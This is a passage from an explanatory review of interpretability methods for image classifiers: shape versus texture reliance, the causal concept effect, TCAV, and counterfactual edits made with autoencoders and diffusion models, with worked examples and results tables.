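Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise further objections to the hybrids. The supposed texture also carries colour and local shape, such as the contours of the chairs in a "chair texture", so an answer that matches the texture may be due to those instead. The texture fills the background, which favours it in networks that add up evidence across the image. The icons that people clicked were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to match shapes.

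Their broader objection is that a forced choice measures preference, meaning which cue the network follows when two cues conflict, rather than reliance, meaning how much worse it does on ordinary images when one cue is missing. A network could prefer texture when the cues conflict and still classify images well without it.

A hypothetical classifier gives each category 2 points if the shape fits and 3 points if the texture fits. It chooses the category with the most points, or "unknown" if no score is above a threshold. A cat shape with elephant skin gets 2 points for "cat" and 3 for "elephant", so the classifier follows texture whenever the two conflict. An ordinary cat gets 5 points. With a threshold of 1, the classifier still recognises the cat without its texture (2 points) or without its shape (3 points), so it relies on neither. With a threshold of 2.5, it fails without the texture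 but succeeds without the shape. The classifier prefers texture equally in both cases, but it doesn't rely on texture at all with the lower threshold and relies on it completely with the higher one.

In this example, removing the cue that decides the prediction when the two conflict always does at least as much harm as removing the other. Burgert and colleagues found the opposite in a real network, which classified the hybrids by texture more often than by shape but performed worst when they disrupted shape. A classifier that adds up evidence could produce this pattern only if the hybrids contained more texture than ordinary images do, or if the alterations removed more of the shape than of the texture. Both turn out to matter, although real networks can also combine cues in more complicated ways.

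### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues altered ordinary photographs in four ways. They cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the patches to disrupt global shape while leaving parts such as an ear mostly intact. They shuffled a 6 × 6 grid, whose patches are about 37 pixels wide, to disrupt local shape as well. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour, so fine patterns fade but strong edges stay. They removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale.

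They checked what each alteration removes using two measurements of texture and two of shape. The texture measurements are how much the brightness varies within small windows and how much of the image's energy is in fine detail. The shape measurements compare the edges of the altered and original images. All four equal 1 for an unaltered image. After 6 × 6 shuffling, the texture measurements stayed at 1.00 and the shape measurements averaged about 0.18. After bilateral filtering, the texture measurements averaged 0.52 and the shape measurements 0.80. Each alteration therefore mainly affects its target, but the filter leaves about half of the measured texture.

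The main test used 16 categories with 50 photographs each. Twenty participants saw each photograph in only one version, again for a fifth of a second, and chose from a list of names instead of icons. The networks classified the same images. The table gives the accuracy that each retained, as a proportion of its accuracy on unaltered images:

| Viewer | Without global shape | Without local shape | With weakened texture | Without colour |
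|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a recent convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet, a convolutional network | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP, an image transformer trained with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks aren't inherently biased towards texture and rely mainly on local shape. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, so the rise from 28% to 62% must come from training. The figure for EfficientNet shows that modern training doesn't always have this effect.

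The sample of photographs was unusually easy, because the researchers mostly chose those that a ResNet-50 had classified with the most confidence. When they tested a ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, it retained an average of 62% of its accuracy after a filter weakened texture and 24% after shuffling patches removed local shape. Local shape still mattered more, but the filter reduced accuracy considerably more than it had on the selected photographs. Zebras were among the categories whose accuracy fell unusually little after shuffling, presumably because a patch 37 pixels wide still shows stripes.

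The pattern also depends on the kind of image. Networks trained on aerial and satellite photographs relied more on texture, and several trained on medical images relied heavily on colour.

Weakening texture is also a much milder change than replacing it. When Geirhos and colleagues tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, its top five guesses included the correct category for only 16.4% of the images, compared with 92.9% of the ordinary photographs. The painted versions generally keep the object's overall shape, so the drop suggests that the network relies heavily on texture. However, a painting's style also introduces misleading patterns and colours, and its brushstrokes can distort contours. The drop therefore measures the effect of substituting the wrong texture, not of weakening the right one as the filter does.

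### The edges that shuffling creates

Shuffling also creates sharp, straight edges where patches from different parts of a picture meet, and a network may lose accuracy because of these edges instead of the missing shape. The texture measurements cannot detect the edges because Burgert and colleagues cap every measurement at 1, so any fine detail the edges add would still give a score of 1.00.

They ran a separate control for this problem. From each shuffled image they copied only the strips along the patch borders, two pixels wide, and laid them over the original photograph. Everything else stayed in place. The figures are the proportions they report for the two versions:

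| Network and grid | Border strips only | Full shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training, 4 × 4 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| ResNet-50, basic training, 8 × 8 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| ResNet-50, modern training, 8 × 8 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| ConvNeXtV2, 8 × 8 | 0.91 | 0.35 |

Shuffling always lowered the score more than the strips alone, so the artificial edges don't explain the whole effect. But for the ResNet-50 with modern training, the strips alone lowered the score from 1 to 0.55, about two thirds of the fall from full shuffling. Burgert and colleagues point out that the strips also interrupt real contours a little, so this control doesn't completely separate the effect of new edges from that of broken shapes. They didn't report the control for the 6 × 6 grid used in the main test. The figure of 28% for local shape is therefore best read as the combined effect of broken shapes and new edges.

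### Comparing equal amounts of damage

Even if a method disrupted only shape, its effect would be hard to compare with the filter's. A large drop in accuracy may mean that a network relies on a cue, or only that the alteration removed a lot of useful information. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the shape measurements cannot be used to tell these explanations apart. Shifting a photograph sideways by five pixels lowers them substantially, although the object remains just as recognisable.

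They propose to compare alterations that make the categories equally hard to tell apart. They describe every image with a fixed set of hand-designed measurements of its detail at different scales and positions, without using the networks under test. From the unaltered images they learn the combinations of these measurements that best separate the 16 categories. They then calculate

J = spread between the categories / spread within the categories

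damage = 1 − J(altered images) / J(unaltered images)

If an alteration lowers J from 4 to 3, for example, its damage is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues also replaced both alterations. They weakened texture with ordinary blur and disrupted shape by smoothly warping the picture, which creates no patch borders. At similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks they tested retained less accuracy under blur than under warping. They conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the reverse of what Burgert and colleagues found.

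Jiang and colleagues attribute the reversal to matching the damage, but much of it may come from using different alterations. At the single setting they used to illustrate each alteration, before any matching, four of the five networks lost more accuracy under blur than under warping. ResNet-50, for instance, retained 64% under blur and 72% under warping. Blur also softens contours, and at that setting one of the two shape measurements fell to 0.57. Some of the loss that they count as reliance on texture could therefore come from damage to shape.

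The damage scale records how much harder the categories become to separate with hand-designed measurements, but a trained network may use quite different information. Jiang and colleagues also fit the scale to the same 800 images on which they calculate J for the unaltered photographs. With up to 512 components for 800 images, some of the original separation may be due to overfitting, and almost any alteration would destroy that part. The researchers acknowledge that their conclusion depends on the chosen alterations, networks, images and measurements.

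Comparing two networks under the same alteration is easier, because both receive identical images and researchers don't have to match an amount of blur to an amount of shuffling. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, compared an ordinary ResNet-34 with one that had also learned to imitate a network trained on recordings from an event camera, a sensor that registers only changes in brightness and so captures edges well. The second network classified the hybrids by shape more often, and its accuracy fell faster as the researchers shuffled smaller and smaller patches. Both the conflict test and the suppression test therefore indicated that the second network depended more on shape. Patch borders could still have contributed to the faster drop in accuracy, because a network that depends on edges may also be more easily misled by the false edges they create.

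## Adding and removing a concept in generated images: the causal concept effect

Blurring a photograph or shuffling its patches damages more than the property it targets. Researchers who control how images are generated can avoid this by producing two images that differ in one concept and comparing the classifier's outputs. In 2019, Goyal and colleagues turned this comparison into a measure called the causal concept effect (CaCE). They first tested it on images drawn by a program, then used a generative model to estimate it for images that nobody can redraw exactly.

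### The definition and the graph behind it

For a classifier f, an image I and a concept C that is either present (1) or absent (0),

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here f(I) is the probability that the classifier gives to one class, so CaCE lies between −1 and 1. If the concept is "car" and the class is "bicycle", CaCE is the average bicycle probability when every scene has a car minus the average when the same scenes have no cars.

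The definition assumes this causal graph:

car, bicycle, background, lighting → image → classifier's output

The first arrow represents the process that makes the picture, which may be a camera photographing a real street or a program pasting a car onto a photograph. The second arrow represents the classifier, which the researcher knows exactly. Cars and bicycles tend to occur together, for reasons outside the graph. The intervention do(car = 1) puts a car in every scene and leaves the bicycles as they were, whereas selecting photographs that already contain cars would also yield more bicycles.

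The definition of CaCE includes the process that makes the picture, so a classifier can have several CaCE values for the same concept. For example, pasting one cut-out car onto every photograph may have a different effect from having real cars in the street.

CaCE is an average effect, so it can hide effects that cancel out. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a model whose inputs are independent coin tosses and whose output is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Every input has a CaCE of zero, even though flipping any one of them always changes the output.

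### Coloured bars

In the simplest test by Goyal and colleagues, each image shows one bar. The class is its orientation, horizontal or vertical, and the concept is its colour, red or green. The researchers can redraw any bar in the other colour without changing its position or width, so they can compute the true CaCE. They compared it with the plain difference in conditional means,

E[f(I) | C = 1] − E[f(I) | C = 0]

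which uses the images as they are and only sorts them by colour.

When 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical bars were red, the true effect of colour was 0.00, but the conditional difference was 0.21 because orientation confounded the comparison. Suppose there are 100 bars of each orientation and the classifier is always right. Of the 100 red bars, 60 are horizontal, so the average probability the classifier assigns to "horizontal" is 0.6 for red bars. For green bars it is 0.4. The difference is 0.2, even though the classifier doesn't use colour.

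When 99% of the bars in one class and 1% in the other are red, the same calculation gives a conditional difference of 0.98 for a perfect classifier that ignores colour and 1.00 for one that uses only colour, although their CaCE values are 0 and 1. The network that Goyal and colleagues trained on such data had a conditional difference of 1.00 and a true effect of 0.58, so it used colour to some extent.

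A strong correlation in the training data did not always make the network use colour. With 90% and 10% red bars and enough training data, the true effect was still zero. With 98% and 2% it was 0.47.

### What TCAV measures

The other baseline was TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To test whether stripes matter for "zebra", a researcher collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate their activations in one layer. The concept vector v is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets. For each zebra photograph x, the researcher then calculates how the zebra score changes with a tiny step in that direction:

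S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

where a is the layer's activations for x and h is the rest of the network, up to the zebra score. The TCAV score is the proportion of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive. Kim and colleagues typically repeat the procedure 500 times with different random pictures, and accept the concept only if the scores differ significantly from 0.5.

TCAV gave colour a score of 0.76 on the bars with 60% and 40% red, and 1.0 on those with 90% and 10%, although the true effect was zero in both cases. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the correlation between colour and class caused these false scores.

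This can happen because of how TCAV chooses its direction, even though TCAV, unlike the conditional difference, tests a change in the activations. Suppose a layer has one unit for colour and one for orientation, and the class score depends only on orientation. If the colour unit is noisy, a linear classifier trained to recognise red bars will do better by also using orientation, since red bars are more often horizontal. It might learn the direction v = (1, 0.3). A step along v then raises the "horizontal" score for every image, so the TCAV score is 1.

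However, 0.76 and 0.00 are not on the same scale. TCAV counts only the sign of each change, and its neutral value is 0.5. If making a bar red raises the output by 0.001 in 76% of images, the TCAV score can be 0.76 while CaCE rounds to 0.00. A high TCAV score beside a low CaCE therefore doesn't prove that TCAV is wrong, but it does show that the score is a poor measure of an effect's size.

TCAV scores also depend on the choice of layer. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) reports contradictory scores from different layers of one network on synthetic images, even though a linear classifier could recognise the shapes in those images from every layer with over 93% accuracy.

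### Two ways to generate the missing image

No program can redraw an ordinary photograph with one concept changed, so Goyal and colleagues trained a conditional variational autoencoder to approximate this. One network, the encoder, compresses an image into a probability distribution over short lists of numbers called latent vectors. A second network, the decoder, turns a latent vector z back into an image. Both networks also receive the image's class and concept labels, so z only needs to contain what the labels leave out, such as a bar's position.

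The first estimator, Dec-CaCE, uses only the decoder. The researchers draw a random z and choose a class label. They decode z once with the concept on and once with it off, run the classifier on both images and calculate the difference between the outputs. The estimate is the average difference over many random z.

The class label has to stay fixed within each pair. If almost all green bars in the data are vertical, a decoder that receives only the label "green" will usually draw a vertical bar, and the pair will differ in orientation as well as colour.

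The second estimator, EncDec-CaCE, starts from a real image. The encoder infers z, and the decoder produces a new image from z with the concept label flipped. The researchers compare the classifier's output for the real image with its output for the generated one. Unlike Dec-CaCE, this method can therefore examine chosen images, such as those the classifier gets wrong. In one example, a classifier was trained on data in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. It gave an image of a woman with glasses a probability of 0.88 for "woman" and the generated version without glasses 0.40, an effect of 0.48.

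### How close the estimates came

Besides the bars, Goyal and colleagues used scenes with an object pasted into them. They adapted these from the dataset in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019), which combines ten kinds of object with ten kinds of scene. They kept a single object at a fixed size and position, and trained classifiers to distinguish bathrooms from showers, which they chose because the two are easy to confuse. When the scenes were easier to tell apart, the object had zero effect, so the values below are possible but not typical.

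The two percentages in each row are the shares of images in each class that contain the concept. The two classes are horizontal and vertical bars, or bathrooms and showers.

| Concept and its frequency | True CaCE | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE | Conditional difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar, 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Red bar, 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Red bar, 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
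| Pasted object, 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.154 | 0.078 | 0.23 |
| Pasted object, 99% and 1% | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 | 0.841 |
| Pasted object, 99% and 50% | 0.328 | 0.31 | 0.291 | 0.49 |

Dec-CaCE is close to the true effect in every row. EncDec-CaCE measures only about half the effect in the two rows with 99% and 1%, and almost none of it for the bars with 99% and 50%.

Goyal and colleagues don't explain the shortfall, but writing out the calculation suggests two possible reasons. For a real image that contains the concept,

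f(real) − f(flipped) = [f(real) − f(rebuilt)] + [f(rebuilt) − f(flipped)]

where "rebuilt" is the decoder's version of the image with its original concept label. The first bracket has nothing to do with the concept. It measures how the classifier responds to whatever the autoencoder lost or blurred, and it can push the estimate up or down. Dec-CaCE compares two decoded images, so this error doesn't arise. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) describes an encoder-based method that also avoids it, by comparing the altered image with the rebuilt one instead of the real one.

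The second bracket can be too small. A z inferred from a red bar may still contain some information about the bar's colour, and the decoder may then draw a partly red bar despite the label "green". A random z contains no information about a particular bar's colour, which could explain why Dec-CaCE did better.

The shortfall isn't inevitable. On handwritten digits in 13 colours, both estimators came within 0.005 of the true effect at every level of correlation. At the strongest correlation, the true effect was 0.094, the estimates were 0.097 and 0.099, and the conditional difference was 0.154. The quality of the generator also mattered. An autoencoder with convolutional layers gave estimates 8% to 49% closer to the true values than a simpler one did.

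### Hair colour without a true value

Goyal and colleagues trained classifiers to label photographs of celebrities as male or female and estimated the effect of blonde hair. The true effect is unknown for these photographs, so they compared their estimates with one from StarGAN, another image generator, which changes hair colour realistically. When 99% of the women and 1% of the men in the training data were blonde, the StarGAN estimate was 0.523. The other estimates were 0.513 for EncDec-CaCE, 0.585 for Dec-CaCE and 0.752 for the conditional difference.

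The paper calls the StarGAN values approximate ground truth, but agreement with them shows only that two generators lead to similar answers. Both generators could make the same mistake, for example by altering make-up along with hair colour. The researchers also computed the StarGAN values by the EncDec procedure, comparing each real photograph with a generated one. This may partly explain why EncDec-CaCE matches those values better than Dec-CaCE does, although it was usually less accurate on the bars and pasted objects.

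### What has to stay the same

CaCE requires a researcher to change one concept and leave the others alone, but some concepts affect others. If an editor makes a face older, for example, it is unclear whether the hair should turn grey. A researcher who keeps the hair colour fixed measures only the effect of the other signs of age, while one who lets the hair turn grey measures the whole effect of ageing, including the part that passes through hair colour.

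*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) uses a causal model of the concepts to generate several possible older versions of the same face, then calculates the probability that the classifier would call the person old. It can also test concepts separately. In one example, changing a man's hair colour was sufficient for the classifier to label him old, but adding glasses was not. The causal model makes explicit which concepts are assumed to influence which, but someone still has to choose those assumptions.

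The other requirement is that the generator has not learned the confounding. Goyal and colleagues give the example of a generator that adds cars when it should add only bicycles. In the bars example, suppose a classifier ignores colour, but the generator also turns a horizontal bar vertical in 20% of the cases in which it changes red to green. The classifier's output then falls from 1 to 0 in those cases, so the estimate for horizontal bars is 0.2 instead of zero, about the same as the misleading conditional difference.

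Generators are most likely to make this mistake when the classifier's training data are heavily confounded. Reddy (2022), in *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding*, notes that generating counterfactual images becomes more difficult as confounding increases. Good results on mildly correlated data therefore don't guarantee good results on heavily confounded data, where the concern is greatest. Newer generators such as diffusion models can also alter attributes that should stay fixed, as Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) show in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*.

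### Two checks that a faulty generator can pass

Goyal and colleagues propose two checks for cases without a known true effect, and tried both on the coloured digits. The positive check uses the class label itself as the concept. If the generator turns a 3 into a 7, a good classifier should change its answer completely. With ten classes, they average the absolute change in probability over all ten, so a complete change from one digit to another gives

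(1 + 1 + 0 + … + 0) / 10 = 0.2

because one probability falls by 1, another rises by 1 and the rest stay at zero. They measured 0.152, about three quarters of this maximum.

As a null check, the researchers added a dummy concept that should have no effect to half of the images at random, independently of the digit. Its estimated effect was 0.003, close to the expected zero.

Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that passing these checks doesn't show an estimate is correct, although failing them suggests it is badly wrong. The positive check shows that the generator can draw recognisable digits. The null check uses a concept unrelated to anything else in the data, so the generator has no confounding to learn. A generator that sometimes rotates bars when it recolours them could pass both checks and still give a false effect for colour.

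A harder null check would use a concept that correlates strongly with the class but that the classifier cannot have learned. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) built such a case in *ICON decomposition* with photographs of skin lesions. They trained a classifier on images without a simulated microscope lens artefact, then added the lens to some test images, mostly those of melanoma. As they raised the correlation between lens and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94, a linear probe attributed up to 12% of the total importance to the lens, although the classifier had not been trained on it.

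Their own method, which divides the variance of a layer's activations among many concepts, attributed less than 1% of it to the lens in the last two layers. The method doesn't intervene, however, and an unfamiliar artefact can still change a classifier's output, for instance by covering part of the lesion. The researchers could measure the lens's effect by comparing the output for the same photograph with and without it.

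Rane and colleagues also used a simulator that draws small images from a known causal graph. Of 100 candidate concepts, 85 had no effect on the network's activations. A linear probe's importance scores for these irrelevant concepts increased by a factor of 8 to 12 as their correlation with the relevant ones rose from 0 to 0.6, while the new method's scores increased by a factor of only 1.0 to 1.2. At the network's final output, however, a standard regression measure was slightly more accurate than the new method.

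### Birds assembled from parts

Larger synthetic datasets let researchers measure true effects in images with more varied content. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) render birds from five parts: 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 6 pairs of wings and 9 tails. They picked 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations at random as species. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with varying viewpoints, lighting and background objects.

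To remove a beak, the software renders the same scene again without it, which leaves no grey patch or visible seam. A bird without a beak would still be off-distribution for a network trained only on complete birds. The training images therefore include birds with missing parts, each labelled with equal probability for every species that has all the remaining parts.

A part's importance in an image is how much the class score falls when the part is removed. To test an explanation method, Hesse and colleagues rank the parts by this measured importance and by the importance the explanation assigns them, then calculate the rank correlation ρ between the two rankings. The score is (1 + ρ)/2, so 1 means identical rankings and 0.5 means no correlation. They tested 24 combinations of explanation method and network, and all did poorly on this measure. The explanations usually found the important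 parts but often ranked them wrongly.

They also tested the search that swaps cells between two feature maps. Even when two birds faced the same way and differed in only one part, the search made an average of 1.65 swaps between regions that had no part in common. When about four parts differed, the average was 2.75. Because the differences between the birds were known, this is stronger evidence than the odd swaps in real photographs, where a leg might have mattered to the classifier. The wide receptive fields of late layers could still account for some of the mismatched swaps here.

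The importance values can miss redundant parts, such as the beak and tail of a species in which both are unique, because the method removes single parts. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that this treats each part as if it acted separately. They also recommend using natural images alongside the synthetic ones.

### Known effects in recent benchmarks

Researchers still use the birds to compare explanation methods. *SIC* (2025) introduces an image classifier designed to be interpretable and reports a ranking score of 0.72 for the classifier's explanations. BagNet, an older network that classifies small patches separately, scored 0.76. ProtoPNet, which compares regions with examples from the training data, scored 0.24, which is below 0.5 and means its rankings tended to run opposite to the measured effects. *ConEx* (2026) and *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*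 (2026) also use the dataset to evaluate attribution maps.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) extends the approach to silhouettes of the birds, time series made from their outlines, and tables of numbers. It distinguishes the features that determine the correct label from those that affect the model's prediction, and uses only the second group as ground truth. None of the nine explanation methods tested was consistently accurate across the three kinds of data.

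On tables, the plain gradient scored 0.98 out of 1 for similarity with the true importances. But Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define the true importance of a number in a table as the change in output when that number falls by one hundredth of its range. The gradient measures the effect of an extremely small change, so it should match this definition almost automatically. On the silhouettes, where the intervention removes a whole part, the gradient scored only 0.38. The ranking of explanation methods therefore depends partly on which intervention defines the true effects, even when those effects are known.

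*LIBERTy* (2026) uses CaCE as a reference value for explanations of language models' predictions. It compares the explanations with each concept's CaCE across a dataset and with the concept's effect in a single text. The texts come from a fully specified process that includes a language model with its randomness switched off, so researchers can change one concept and generate the text again while holding every other input constant. If the new concept leads to different wording elsewhere in the text, that difference counts as part of the effect.

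## Editing one property of a photograph with a diffusion model

The autoencoders that Goyal and colleagues used had to learn each concept from labelled images. Newer image editors take any photograph and a written instruction, such as "change the fur color to black", so researchers don't have to train a generator for each concept. In *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler (2025) used such an editor to change a property gradually while recording a classifier's output. Their method measures the effect in a single photograph, whereas the causal concept effect is an average over many.

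### Turning up an edit

The editor is a diffusion model, which makes an image by starting from noise and removing a little of it at a time. At each step, a network e predicts the noise in the current version z. A text-guided model makes this prediction both with the instruction c and without it, and combines the results:

ē = e(z, ∅) + s · [e(z, c) − e(z, ∅)]

∅ stands for the missing instruction, and s is the guidance scale. If one entry of the prediction is 2 without the instruction and 3 with it, the combined value is 3 at s = 1 and 7 at s = 5. A larger s exaggerates the difference the instruction makes, so the fur comes out darker. A separate scale controls how closely the result resembles the original photograph, and Penzel and Denzler kept it fixed.

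In their main example, they edited a photograph of a light-furred dog, raising s from 1.05 to 14.7 in steps of 0.15 to produce 92 versions. They ran the classifier on each version and plotted its output against s, which shows where the prediction begins to change and whether it flips. The method needs only the classifier's outputs, not its weights.

However, the guidance scale s does not measure fur colour. With the same settings, one animal's fur darkened earlier than another's, and the predictions flipped at different values of s.

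### The property gradient score

To summarise the curve in one number, Penzel and Denzler average its steepness. They call the result the expected property gradient magnitude:

score = (1/n) Σₓ |∇ₓ F(Iₓ)|

Iₓ is the version of the photograph at step x, F(Iₓ) is the classifier's output for it, and n is the number of versions. The slope ∇ₓ F is estimated from the outputs for neighbouring versions. A score of 0.01 means the output changes by an average of one percentage point per step.

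A gradual edit can reveal an effect that comparing only the first and last images misses. In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, the later conference version, Penzel and Denzler imagine changing a young person's hair from brown to grey and then to white. A classifier might rate the person as older when the hair is grey, but as young again when it is white, because some young people dye their hair platinum blonde. If its output for "old" is 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 in turn, the first and last outputs are the same, although the output changes by 0.4 at every step.

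With only two versions, the score reduces to |F(I₁) − F(I₀)|, the size of the before-and-after difference. The absolute value prevents effects in opposite directions from canceling when a researcher averages the scores of many photographs. It also removes the direction of the effect, so the researcher still needs to look at the curve.

### Ten thousand shuffles

Random fluctuations in the output also produce a positive score. To rule them out, Penzel and Denzler shuffle the outputs among the edit strengths 10,000 times and recalculate the score each time. They call the effect significant if fewer than 1% of the shuffles give a score as extreme as the original.

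For a smooth curve, the original score is unusually low. For example, outputs of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 change by 0.25 at each step, but by an average of 0.69 when shuffled into the order 0.5, 0, 1, 0.25, 0.75. A curve that swings up and down at every step can have an unusually high score, so the test has to check for both low and high scores.

A significant result shows that the output depends on the strength of the edit. The effect may still be small, because a tiny but steady drift also produces a significant result. The test also doesn't identify which property caused the change. If the editor gradually narrows the dog's snout while it darkens the fur, the output may depend on the snout, and the test will still give p < 0.01.

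### Cats, dogs and fur colour

Penzel and Denzler tested the method on classifiers whose dependence on a property they could influence through the training data. They asked a vision-language model whether the animal in each photograph had dark fur, and checked its sorting by hand. They then trained one network on all the photographs, one on dark cats and light dogs only, and one on light cats and dark dogs only. The table gives the accuracy of each network on each kind of test set:

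| Training data | All test photographs | Dark cats and light dogs | Light cats and dark dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 90.71% | 92.52% | 89.22% |
| Dark cats and light dogs | 69.40% | 93.92% | 45.78% |
| Light cats and dark dogs | 70.93% | 48.45% | 92.75% |

When the usual link between fur colour and animal was reversed, both biased networks did slightly worse than guessing. A network that relied only on fur colour would have got almost every animal wrong, so both must have used something else as well. The accuracies therefore don't show whether fur colour decides the prediction for a particular photograph.

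For the light-furred dog, the edits gave these scores:

| Network | Fur colour: score | Fur colour: prediction flips | Background brightness: score | Background brightness: prediction flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | .0099 | No | .00060 | No |
| Trained on dark cats | .0109 | Yes | .00006 | No |
| Trained on dark dogs | .0110 | Yes | .00013 | No |

Both biased networks' predictions changed as the fur darkened, while the unbiased network kept predicting "dog". All six effects were statistically significant, including the background score of .00006, which is far too small to matter in practice.

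The three networks have almost the same fur score, even though only two of them changed their answer. This can happen because the score measures the total distance the output travels, averaged over the steps, so many small reversals can add up to as much as one large change. Assuming the scores come from the 92 versions described above, an output that rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the 91 steps scores about 1/91, or .011, which is what the biased networks scored. The unbiased network's .0099 corresponds to a total movement of about 0.9. Its probability for "cat" never crossed 0.5, so it can only have moved that far by going up and down.

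Scores also depend on the number of versions. With twice as many steps between the same endpoints, a steady rise from 0 to 1 would get half the score. This makes scores from different set-ups hard to compare.

The networks are easier to tell apart when the edit is applied to more photographs. Across all the dark-furred cats in the test set, Penzel and Denzler report mean scores of .0015 for the unbiased network, .0047 for the one trained on dark cats and .0031 for the one trained on dark dogs. Comparing the networks on the same edited images also partly checks for side effects. If the editor had altered something that any cat classifier responds to, the unbiased network's output should have changed too. That output did change a little, which could be due to a side effect or to a slight use of fur colour.

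Penzel and Denzler also tested how well the score predicts whether an edit changes a network's answer. With the best threshold, its predictions were correct in 84.27% and 82.20% of cases for the two biased networks. Predictions made by comparing heat maps of important image regions before and after the edit were correct in at most 67.70% of cases. This comparison is uneven because the score is calculated from the classifier's outputs along the same edit, and checking whether the output crosses 0.5 would give the correct answer every time.

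### When the editor changes the animal

Penzel and Denzler asked the editor to darken or brighten the background and keep the fur colour unchanged, but the edits sometimes failed. In one case the background hardly changed, but the animal did. In another the background changed correctly, but the editor also replaced the subject. Because both edits altered the subject, a classifier's response to either image would be weak evidence of how the background affects its prediction.

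For a larger test, Penzel and Denzler therefore replaced the editor with ordinary image processing that brightened or darkened the pixels near the edges of each photograph. This assumes that the animal is in the centre. The unbiased network still labelled some of the edited dog photographs as cats, and they suspect that the edit had also changed the brightness of the pixels showing the animal.

Penzel and Denzler connect these failures to a theorem about causal models. Knowing which properties occur together in images does not generally determine what should happen when someone changes one of them. An editor could therefore reproduce its training images perfectly and still change the wrong properties. They conclude that people have to inspect the edited images, and they checked the fur edits in their ten-photograph tests by hand. Inspection would catch a replaced animal but could easily miss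 a faint change in texture that affects the classifier.

### Patches on skin and toys on a turntable

The score also works with images that don't come from a diffusion model. Many photographs of harmless moles in a public collection contain colourful patches, so a classifier can learn to treat a patch as a sign that the lesion is harmless. Penzel and Denzler took ten photographs of melanomas that the networks had classified correctly and blended five different patches into each one, varying each patch from fully transparent to fully opaque.

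Across four network architectures, the scores ranged from .00208 to .00531 after training on data with patches, and from .00001 to .00061 after training on data without them. On average, the biased ResNet-18's prediction changed from melanoma to harmless. This evidence is stronger than that for fur colour because the researchers know exactly which pixels they altered. The networks trained without patches also responded much less to the same images, so damage from the blending cannot explain most of the effect.

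In the last experiment, Penzel and Denzler placed a toy elephant, a giraffe and a stegosaurus on a turntable and photographed them from all sides. They used CLIP, the transformer trained with captions, to measure how well each photograph matched the animal's name. The match was best when the toy stood sideways and worst when it faced towards or away from the camera. Comparing only the front and back views would have missed most of this effect, and comparing only the start and end of a full turn would have shown no effect.

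They also followed eight architectures through 100 rounds of training on faces labelled young or old, and after each round they measured the effect of turning one young person's hair grey. In one architecture, DenseNet, the effect rose and fell sharply even late in training, although the network classified the original photograph correctly after every round. How much it relied on hair colour for this face therefore depended on when training stopped.

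### Searching for any edit that flips the prediction

A researcher can only use this method to test a property that somebody has thought of. Visual counterfactual explanations don't require one. As in the bird experiment, a search looks for a small change that flips the prediction, but a generator now supplies the new content. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LeapFactual*, write the usual objective as

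loss = classification loss for the target class + λ · distance from the original

where λ sets how much closeness matters. Diffusion methods typically add noise to the photograph and then remove it in steps. At each step, they calculate the classifier's gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the image would most reduce the classification loss, and shift the image that way.

The classifier learned from clean images, so it needs a clean version of the partly denoised image. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to provide one. DiME, the older method, runs the remaining denoising steps each time, which is slow. FastDiME estimates the clean image in one step, but the estimate is less accurate and can make the gradient unreliable.

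The classifier's gradient may also point away from natural-looking images. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) splits the gradient into a part along the generator's current direction and a part at right angles to it, and weakens only the part that points against the generator's direction. If the generator's direction is (1, 0) and the classifier's gradient is (−1, 2), the paper's settings reduce the −1 to about −0.11 and leave the 2 unchanged. This produces better pictures but makes the result depend on the generator's training as well as on the classifier.

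### Realistic edits that mislead

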